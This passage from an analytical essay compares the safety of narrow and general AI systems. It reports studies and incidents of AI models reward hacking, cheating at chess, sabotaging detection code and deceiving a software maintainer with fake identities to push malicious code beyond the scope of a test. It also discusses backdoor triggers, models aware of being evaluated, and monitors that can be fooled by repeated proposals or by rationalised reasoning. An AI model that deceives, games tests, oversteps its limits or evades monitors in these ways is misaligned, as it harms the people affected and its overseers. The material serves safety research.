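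*OODBench* compares how general models perform on easy and hard pictures. It doesn't compare them with specialists, which might have done even worse on the hard set. The results therefore show that broad training doesn't eliminate the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases, but not how much it reduces that gap.

Broad models can also have trouble noticing that something is new. Dietterich's insect classifier needed a way to reject leaves, and developers now use CLIP for this kind of task. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* tested CLIP-based methods when the conditions and the objects changed at the same time. All of them became significantly worse at separating known from unknown categories. The two changes often occur together in practice, such as when a robot moves to a new country and encounters unfamiliar objects under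 unfamiliar lighting.

### Knowing the consequences and choosing badly

The image tests measure whether a system can tell what it's looking at. A system that acts also has to change its plans when the facts change. For example, if a program is writing a lot of data to a company's file server, waiting for an engineer may be safe, but it becomes dangerous if the program turns out to be encrypting everyone's files.

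Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, used pairs of situations like this to test 12 language models. Each model first chose from a list of actions. It then saw the same situation with an added update that made the original best choice wrong. The researchers measured how often a model stuck with its old answer:

$$\text{brittleness} = P(\text{keeps the old answer after the update} \mid \text{chose it before the update})$$

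If a model chooses correctly in 90 of 100 situations and sticks with that choice in 27 of those 90 after the update, its brittleness is 30%. The measure excludes situations the model got wrong at the start, so a lack of basic ability doesn't count as brittleness.

The safety test had 351 situations. In some, an AI system had to weigh its own survival against people's safety. Others involved competing claims on a limited resource, or a conflict between a system's goals and human oversight. For comparison, the researchers made similar changes to 200 questions about everyday common sense.

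| Model | Brittleness, safety decisions | Brittleness, common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 32.4% | 15.1% |

All 12 models were more brittle on safety decisions than on common sense. Models that got the original situation right did not always adapt to the update. In the situations about limited resources, every model chose correctly more than 90% of the time at first, but their brittleness ranged from 13.7% to 90%.

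The models often understood what had changed. When the researchers asked three of them what the old action would now lead to, the models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of 320 brittle cases. In 76% of the explanations examined for failures from 11 models, the model rejected a whole type of action whatever the circumstances. The models seem to have learned a rule such as "don't take drastic action" without learning when to make an exception, much as Waymo's software misapplied a rule about keeping out of a bus's way.

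Choi and Kwon's measure may exaggerate the problem, though, because a model on the internet should be suspicious of a message that says there is an emergency and tells it to shut something down immediately. Seven of the models averaged 25% brittleness in the original test. When the researchers told them the update was unverified, this rose to 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's brittleness rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Some of what the test counts as brittleness is therefore reasonable distrust, but not all of it, since brittleness was still 22.5% when the researchers told the models the update was verified.

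The models did much better in 24 more realistic cases, where the new information came from sensors and monitoring software. They rarely stuck with the dangerous action. These cases were too few to give a reliable failure rate, but they suggest that 32.4% is a poor estimate of how often deployed agents make this mistake.

In the same 24 cases, three safety filters that looked only at the proposed action caught none of the dangerous choices, because actions like "log and wait" seem harmless on their own. A fourth safeguard, a language model that could also see the system's current state, caught all 24 and didn't block any correct responses.

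This comparison included no narrow system. A simple monitor that stops any program encrypting thousands of files would pass the file server test every time, but it couldn't attempt the other situations. It would also stop a legitimate backup program that encrypts files. General models can represent the difference between a backup and an attack, although they don't always act on it.

### Skill at carrying out the wrong task

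A language model might also recognise an obvious harmful request but miss the same request inside a larger project. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested this with eight models that could use 53 simulated tools, such as web search and a computer terminal. The test had 60 harmless tasks and 375 harmful ones, which varied in how many steps they needed and how well hidden their purpose was.

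Hiding a task's purpose made models consistently less likely to refuse. Task length had a less predictable effect. Some models refused long tasks more often than short ones, but the researchers think this was partly because the models couldn't work out how to do them. If so, that apparent safety would disappear as the models became more capable.

The researchers conclude that capability magnifies a model's existing safety profile. Their main evidence is a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model. The standard version refused 74.4% of harmful tasks, while the "thinking" version, which reasons at length before acting, refused 27.2%. The researchers also measured severity, the share of a task's harmful steps that a model carries out. The standard version scored 0.24 and the thinking version 0.69.

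Both versions were highly capable across a broad range of tasks, so neither capability nor breadth can explain such a large difference. Their training probably explains it. When the researchers told the thinking version which tool to use at each step, its refusal rate rose to 70.1%. Planning a long task seems to have made it less likely to evaluate whether it should do the task at all.

The claim that capability magnifies risk is plausible but needs more evidence. The much smaller Qwen3-32B refused only 16% of harmful tasks and had a severity score of 0.79, worse than either large model. The differences in severity among these three models may mostly reflect how often they refused. In a harder real task, a more capable model could probably do more damage after agreeing to help, but a simulation with prepared tool results may not be difficult enough to show this.

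Ma and colleagues also found that models differed in when they refused. About three-quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started a task, and its severity score was only 0.14. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually either refused at the start or kept going, and scored 0.56. A broad model can therefore use what it learns during a task to stop in time, but broad knowledge alone doesn't ensure that it will.

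### Competence and judgement

Ignoring lucky guesses, we can divide the chance of a safe response to an unfamiliar situation into two parts:

$$P(\text{safe response}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{acts safely} \mid \text{understands})$$

Suppose a narrow system understands 60% of unfamiliar situations and acts safely in 95% of those, because its designers gave it a few simple responses. It would then respond safely 57% of the time. A general system that understands 90% but acts safely in only 65% of those would respond safely 58.5% of the time, so its much better understanding would make it only slightly safer overall.

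The best evidence for broad training concerns the variety of the training data. Varied data helped image models keep more of their accuracy when conditions changed, and the models didn't need to be able to do many kinds of tasks to benefit. KataGo's failures also fit this explanation, since its experience was enormous but not very varied.

The experiments with language models mostly concern safe judgement, and they give little reason to expect breadth alone to improve it. Models with similarly broad knowledge made very different choices, and models often chose an action after correctly predicting that it would do harm. So developers can't infer safe judgement from a high score on unfamiliar images or questions. They have to test it directly, for example by changing one fact in a situation that a model already handles well and checking whether its decision changes.

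## How narrow and general systems exploit flawed objectives

A model that adapts well to new facts can still do harm if its objective is wrong. Objectives are often wrong because a score or a set of tests rarely captures everything people want. General models are better than narrow ones at inferring what people meant, but they can also find loopholes that a narrow system cannot represent. Breadth could therefore make specification gaming rarer but more harmful.

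### Loopholes inside a game

In the video game CoastRunners, players race motorboats and earn points by hitting targets along the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Clark and Amodei (2016) describe an agent that researchers trained to maximise its points, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, knocking them over each time they came back. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

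The agent had no concept of a race, so it couldn't recognize circling as a mistake. Training had strengthened whatever control inputs raised the score.

Narrow agents can exploit software bugs too. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes programs trained to play Atari games. One found a series of moves in Q*bert that triggered a bug and earned it a huge number of points. It couldn't change the score in the computer's memory, which would have been much quicker, because it could only move a joystick.

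The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, was just as confined. It could only press a few game buttons, so the worst result of its wrong goal was an uncollected coin. Langosco and colleagues, who ran that experiment, found that the agent made this mistake much less often when they moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels. More varied training helped, as it did with image classifiers, without making the agent any less narrow.

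A small action space limits which loopholes an agent can use, but the remaining ones can still cause harm. The racing boat did no damage because the other boats were simulated. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash could do little except sell, but it could still do damage because it traded in a real market.

### Winning without playing better chess

A chess engine like Stockfish can't cheat, because it can only choose legal moves. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, in which language models were told to beat Stockfish. Each model had access to the computer running the game, so it could try to play better chess or interfere with the software that kept track of the game.

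OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%, though nobody had suggested it. o1-preview won by cheating in about 6% of its games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two less advanced models, tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that ordinary play wouldn't work.

All four models are now outdated. A more serious weakness is that the researchers asked the models to win against a powerful opponent without telling them to play fairly. A person given that instruction at an unfamiliar computer might reasonably suspect a hacking puzzle. The study is therefore better evidence of what a general model can do to a chess game than of how often one would cheat in ordinary use.

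METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in more ordinary work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR says the rates likely differ because models could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When asked for a faster program in one of these tasks, o3 wrote one that skipped the calculation and looked up the answer the scoring software had already worked out.

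METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this sort of behaviour, and it answered no every time. The CoastRunners agent cheated because it couldn't represent the purpose of a race, but o3 could apparently represent the purpose of its task and cheated anyway. Choi and Kwon similarly found that models often chose an action after predicting that it would do harm. A better grasp of what people mean therefore removes one cause of specification gaming, but a model can still act against what it has correctly identified as the user's intent.

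These studies don't clearly show whether broader systems game their objectives more often. The boat would probably circle in nearly every race, because circling was the best strategy for its score, whereas o3 gamed fewer than 1% of the software tasks. But nobody gave the boat and o3 the same task, and researchers tend to publish the games in which something goes wrong. There is much stronger evidence that breadth changes the kind of loophole a system exploits. o1-preview attacked the software that ran its game, o3 attacked the test, and a model with internet access can also try to exploit other people.

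### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models access to the real internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran the task 122 times.

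In ten of those runs, a model took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. After an outside developer examined code from the model in a safe environment and warned the maintainers, Mythos 5 used another fake account to vouch for the change. It was still pressing them when its computing allowance ran out, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

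The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes this as a serious incident even though it caused no real-world harm. In several cases, the model failed only because an alert human stopped it.

This was an attempt at specification gaming on a much larger scale than the boat's. The objective was to get the data, and UK AISI wanted the model to do so by breaking into the simulated network. Mythos 5 came to believe that a machine on that network downloaded software from the project, so it saw the project as a possible route to the data. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and UK AISI attributes the deception to the model's persistence in pursuing the task. This is much like what we would expect from the theoretical argument for power-seeking, since a capable agent found other people useful for a goal unrelated to them.

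The test was also at fault. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, so the model could hardly complete the task honestly. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions. The institute hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access to something) because it thought models with alignment training wouldn't need the instruction.

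Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's usual safeguards were off. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen this kind of social engineering against real people in earlier incidents or internal tests. Anthropic was slightly more lenient about how far the model had exceeded its task, because it had tried permitted methods first. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

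Similar incidents have happened elsewhere, although they seem to be rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four others, in which Claude models broke into real systems after their testers told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. That total greatly overstates the number of opportunities for such an incident, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, and far fewer would have involved a hacking task.

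### Replaying the incident

One defence of Mythos 5 is that it mistook the maintainer for part of the test. During the incident, it described real people as "personas" created for the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident without internet access, with another program simulating the responses. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

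With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting those in which it only prepared further steps. The rule of three gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 88% for the true rate.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. This result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When they were asked whether the maintainer was real, only three Claude models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) clearly acted against their own answers.

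Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments of this sort, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more than Anthropic's less capable models did. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded completing tasks too heavily, though they didn't have the training data to check.

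Bad reasoning like this could also defeat a common safeguard, in which one model monitors another's reasoning for harmful intentions. If the reasoning describes an attack on a real person as a harmless exercise, the monitor may not flag it. Anthropic found that, for this reason, one of its monitors probably wouldn't have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident.

Anthropic's own replays were more encouraging, at least for the beginning of an attack. In replays from early points in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic added a remark about possible harm to real people to the model's reasoning so far, according to Bot Mutiny. But once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped unprompted in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers.

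Timing may explain much of the difference between the two sets of replays, since the institute added its information when the model was about to submit the code. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". Alternatively, a warning may have more effect when it appears in the model's own reasoning than when it is one fact among many in a summary. In either case, the same information was much less effective at stopping an attack already under way than at preventing one.

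### Why newer models attacked less

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the institute created 100 simulated hacking tasks and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also looked at the models' reasoning in runs where they didn't complete an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
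| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have an attack rate of zero, but GPT-5.5's is much less reassuring. It mostly held back because it rated an attack as difficult, so a more capable model with the same disposition might have attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its true rate could be higher.

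The later Claude models reversed the trend. Every model in the table is general, and some of the newest and most capable have among the lowest rates, so neither breadth nor capability makes this behaviour inevitable.

Anthropic and the institute disagree about what caused the improvement, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. The institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Suspicion may have had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought the victims were real.

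AI models are still becoming more aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. The post criticises the company for giving little idea of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Researchers could investigate by making tests more realistic, or by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and checking whether it behaves worse.

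The measured rate also depends heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a separate Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. The 30% rate is about 100 times the rate at which the institute found Mythos 5.1 delivering malicious code. The results don't contradict each other because the tests measured different things, but neither rate measures how often the model would misbehave in someone's office. Mythos 5.1 did much better than the earlier model in both tests.

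Tests before release hadn't predicted the problem either. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, which attacked far less often in the institute's simulations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models records that, after the incidents, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". The CoastRunners boat's bad behaviour, by contrast, was obvious to anyone who watched it for a minute.

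### Bad behaviour that spreads

Mythos 5 could correctly identify an attack as harmful and still carry it out. Earlier experiments suggest how training might produce this, and why training a general model on only one subject also affects its behavior on others.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as its view of humans and AI. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on those questions. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* because nothing in the training examples mentioned such views.

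They also trained models on comparison sets to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the result. Most likely, the model learned something like "I am the kind of assistant that harms its users" from the deception, and applied this to other tasks.

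In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. A developer who didn't know about the phrase could test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

The main result has limits. The model still answered most questions normally, and the researchers had chosen questions that brought out the effect. Few companies would deliberately train a model on thousands of hidden security flaws, but one might unintentionally reward cheating, which Anthropic studied in November 2025.

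In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real Anthropic programming tasks where these methods worked. Cheating on a test does little harm by itself, but as the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of runs.

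Standard safety training on ordinary conversations only partly fixed this. The model then behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training similarly carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, asking a model about its values is a poor test of how it will act on a task that takes hours.

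One of Anthropic's remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This fits Betley and colleagues' result with the security class, since in both experiments the model learned the same actions but no longer had to learn that it was acting against someone's wishes.

These results suggest that training a general model on one job may not make it a narrow system. Michaud and colleagues found that unwanted skills can survive attempts to prune them. "Emergent Misalignment" reports that training a model for one job can change how it behaves in all the others. Suppose a bank trains a general model by rewarding it for closing payment disputes quickly, even when it misleads the customer. The model might become dishonest about more than payments while keeping all its earlier abilities.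 A fraud detector trained on an equally bad objective would only make bad decisions about card transactions, because it does nothing else.

The same tendency to generalise could also help developers. If a few thousand examples of concealed harm can damage a model's behaviour across many subjects, well-chosen examples of honest work might improve it just as widely. The effect of telling the model that cheating was acceptable is some evidence for this. A narrow system offers developers no comparable opportunity.

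### How far instructions help

The CoastRunners agent didn't understand language, so its developers couldn't have told it to finish the race. They would have had to change how it was scored and retrain it. With a general model, a developer can often fix a badly worded objective by adding a sentence, which is probably the strongest reason to think breadth makes specification gaming rarer.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the effect of such instructions in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description, so a model could pass only by ignoring what the user had asked for. OpenAI's GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on short programming puzzles when a stricter instruction told it to stop and report a faulty test, but the same kind of instruction helped much less on larger tasks in real software. Similarly, METR found that o3 still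 cheated in most runs of one research task after being told not to.

An explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5, but not always. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary that already contained 16 facts about the maintainer, the model continued its attack in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%), compared with all 25 before the change. The instruction might have worked better in the user's original request, where models usually find the limits of a task.

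Putting a limit in the original request didn't always work either. In ten of Mythos 5's runs in the July tests, the institute's instructions mistakenly ruled out the part of the network it was meant to attack. The model tried to attack that part anyway in seven of them, according to XenoSpectrum. It had no authority to correct the institute's mistake by ignoring the limit.

An instruction's failure rate matters more when an agent has many chances to break it. If an instruction reduces harmful behaviour from 10% of tasks to 0.1%, a person who gives the agent ten tasks will probably never see a failure, but a company that gives it 100,000 tasks should expect about 100. For a racing boat, 100 failures would mean 100 bad races, but a single failure by an agent that can write to strangers and submit code might compromise a program that thousands of people use.

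Instructions also cover only what someone thought to forbid. Before July 2026, UK AISI hadn't thought it necessary to tell a model not to invent people and use them to pressure a volunteer. The institute concluded that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits. Bot Mutiny reported that it committed to running tests of this kind without internet access until it had stronger controls. Removing internet access would stop a model from reaching real people even if it didn't follow its instructions.

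## Which deployment conditions favour which kind of system

Cutting off a model's internet access or keeping a robotaxi off flooded roads makes the system safer without changing it. Much of the dispute over whether narrow or general systems are safer is therefore easier to settle for a particular deployment.

| Question about the deployment | Answer that favours a narrow system | Answer that favours a general system |
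|---|---|---|
| Can people list the hazards? | Yes, nearly all of them | No, and spotting a new one takes broad knowledge |
| Is there a safe fallback? | Yes, such as stopping | No, so the system may have to improvise |
| Can people undo the harm? | No | Yes |
| How far does the system's reach extend? | Far, and nobody can limit it | Not far |
| Can people supervise it at its speed? | No | Yes |
| Are adversaries present? | Yes | No |
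| Does the system keep learning in use? | Yes | No |

A narrow system's lack of broader knowledge does little harm if engineers can list the hazards. A safe fallback also makes up for missing knowledge, because a machine that can stop when it encounters something unfamiliar doesn't have to identify it. For example, an automatic ferry can hold its position near an unfamiliar buoy. But doing the same beside a burning boat is unsafe, and the ferry can't recognise that danger without some information about fire.

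A general system's unforeseen actions are more dangerous when it can do permanent harm, has a long reach or acts quickly. These conditions matter less for a narrow system if its designers can put a hard limit on the few things it does. But a narrow system's ordinary mistakes can also do permanent harm, as when a robotaxi kills someone. In such cases, the more reliable driver may be safer, even if it is a more general system.

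Adversaries can exploit both kinds of system, including narrow ones such as KataGo, whose opponents found ways to beat it. An attacker can only make a Go program play badly, but may be able to make a general agent do a different task. Either kind of system can continue learning after deployment, but a narrow one is easier to retest after each change because there is less to test.

Most real deployments have some conditions that favour a narrow system and others that favour a general one. Some of these conditions matter far more than others, so counting them wouldn't settle which system they favour overall.

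### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company can use either of two systems for the same job. The narrow one fails once in 10,000 tasks, and each failure costs 1. The general one has an ordinary failure only once in 100,000 tasks, also at a cost of 1, but with probability q it does something disastrous that costs 1,000,000. These numbers are invented. The two systems have the same expected cost per task when

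$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000} + 1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

which gives q = 9 in 100 billion. If disasters are any more common than that, the narrow system is cheaper, even though it fails ten times as often in ordinary use.

The company would have trouble finding out whether q is low enough. By the rule of three, it would need about 33 billion tasks without a disaster to be 95% confident. The test gets shorter in proportion to the worst cost:

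| Worst cost | Break-even q | Disaster-free tasks needed | Time at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 9 in 100 billion | 33 billion | 91 years |
| 10,000 | 9 in a billion | 330 million | 11 months |
| 100 | 9 in 10 million | 3.3 million | 3 days |

Improving the general system's ordinary performance would barely help. Even if it had no ordinary failures, the company would still need 30 billion tasks when the worst cost is 1,000,000.

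Limiting a system's reach can matter more than limiting its breadth. Limiting breadth would help if it made disasters rarer, but it would have to make them 10,000 times rarer to match the effect of reducing the worst loss from 1,000,000 to 100. The company couldn't confirm this by testing without running billions of tasks. By contrast, an engineer can check in an afternoon that a bank account refuses transfers above £100. The exception is a system that plainly lacks the competence to do the harm, such as a chess engine. A partly narrowed general model doesn't qualify, since Michaud and colleagues found that unwanted skills often survive pruning.

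Among other things, the calculation leaves out the disasters a narrow system can cause. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash was extremely narrow, but it could do enormous damage. A narrow system with far-reaching effects needs the same test.

It also treats failures as independent. If 10,000 copies of the general system read the same malicious web page, each can lose its maximum of 100, and the total is 1,000,000 again. The whole fleet therefore needs a limit, as well as each task. *GURU* (2026) reports that in the nuclear industry the main worry of this kind is software faults common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use systems with different designs. Adding more copies doesn't help, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components are prone to correlated faults. Dependence also weakens the test, because a million tasks that would all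 succeed or fail together provide about as much evidence as one.

The most serious omission is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested, which could make even 33 billion tasks without a failure uninformative. A spending limit enforced by the bank doesn't have this weakness, because the bank will refuse any transfer over the limit regardless of why the system requests it.

### A general model with a short list of actions

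Engineers can combine the two kinds of system by keeping a general model's understanding of language and restricting what it does with it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an "action selector", a model that can only translate a request into one of several actions its developers wrote in advance. For example, a shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to a customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings.

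A shop's chatbot can be limited to a list of permitted actions and never shown their results. Not seeing the results protects it from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. But the developers have to think of every useful action, and the chatbot will refuse reasonable requests they didn't foresee. Listing permitted actions is still usually better than listing hazards, because an omission loses the shop a sale instead of causing an accident.

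Individually harmless actions can also be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only search for and move files. If it also reads untrusted files, an attacker could use them to make it find confidential documents and move them to a public drive.

### A simple controller that can take over

Another design, called Simplex, pairs a complex controller with a simple one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the complex controller normally runs the machine, although nobody can guarantee it's safe. A monitor switches to the simple controller when it detects danger. For example, a neural network might fly a drone until the drone gets too close to a wall, and then a short, verified program takes over and brakes. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled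 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the network's "operational authority".

The simple controller must be able to rescue the machine from any state in which it takes over, so engineers calculate a "region of attraction", the set of states from which they can guarantee a recovery. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that this region limits how freely the complex controller can act. If engineers can only prove that the drone will brake in time below 10 mph, the neural network can't fly it at 20 mph, even where that would be safe.

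A monitor that approves actions one at a time has a less obvious flaw. Suppose it wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, and the complex controller can keep proposing alternatives until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor approves at least one of k unsafe proposals is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k$$

or 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. As Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, stress, the controller doesn't have to be trying to beat the monitor. Language models often work by making several attempts, and that is enough.

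Their solution is for the monitor to work out a complete set of safe actions before it checks any proposal. An unsafe action can get through only if the monitor included it in the set by mistake, and the chance of that doesn't depend on how many proposals the model makes or how capable the model is. Developers could even replace the model without redoing the safety argument, as long as the new model can act only through the monitor.

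No monitor can make up for missing information, though. Suppose a kitchen robot has no sense of smell, so fresh milk and spoilt milk are identical to it. Its monitor has to permit serving both equally often. If it permits spoilt milk no more than 1% of the time, it will refuse fresh milk at least 99% of the time. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

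Here α is the chance of permitting an unsafe action, β is the chance of refusing a safe one, and δ measures how well the sensors tell the two cases apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Better sensors can lower both error rates, but with the same sensors, reducing one eventually increases the other.

Simplex works best when engineers can define danger in numbers, such as distance and speed. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that alter a company's cloud computing systems, where the monitor has to judge whether a change makes sense, and that judgement is still probabilistic. Robotaxis are an intermediate case. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer of software that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer also uses AI, so it isn't the simple verified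 program that Simplex calls for, and it didn't keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes that autumn.

### A narrow system that asks for help

A narrow system can also do the routine work and consult a general model when something looks strange. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built such a system for drones. Twenty times a second, a small model compares what the drone observes with records of earlier, uneventful flights. If it finds nothing similar, it calls a large language model, which might notice that the landing pad is covered in burning debris. Until the answer arrives, the drone flies only where it can still either continue its flight or reach one of several safe places that engineers chose beforehand.

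Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested how well general models choose what a boat should do when its autopilot calls them. They showed the models 40 harbour scenes containing hazards such as fires, people in the water and flags that warn of divers below. Each model could choose one of several short routes or hold the boat's position, and the researchers compared its choices with those of a human panel.

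The best model made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always keeping to the right. With only 40 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals for the model (52% to 80%) and for holding position (31% to 60%) overlap, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a route around it. They often missed divers' flags, and mistook people in the water for buoys.

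The best model also took about 16 seconds to answer. A boat moving at one knot travels about 8 metres in that time, but a car at 40 mph travels more than 280 metres. Waymo uses a general model for "hints" about unusual scenes and has found such models too slow to control a car directly. So this design suits slow machines, and fast ones that can reach a safe state by themselves while they wait for an answer.

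A more basic weakness, which robotaxis with remote assistants share, is that the narrow system has to detect when it needs help. Christensen and colleagues avoided this problem in their five trials on the water by raising the alarm by hand. The general model could instead check the scene at regular intervals, but *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) points out that models used this way tend to flag harmless objects, forcing robots to detour around them. CLIP-style image matching is faster but can miss some hazards. *Vision and Language* (2026) found it unreliable for small or flashing ones, such as the lights on an emergency vehicle.

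The other source of help is a person, who may not be much faster. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments in which people needed more than 20 seconds to take control of an automated inland vessel and performed worse when supervising three vessels than one.

### Home robots

A robot that does any household chore would face nearly all of these problems at once. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

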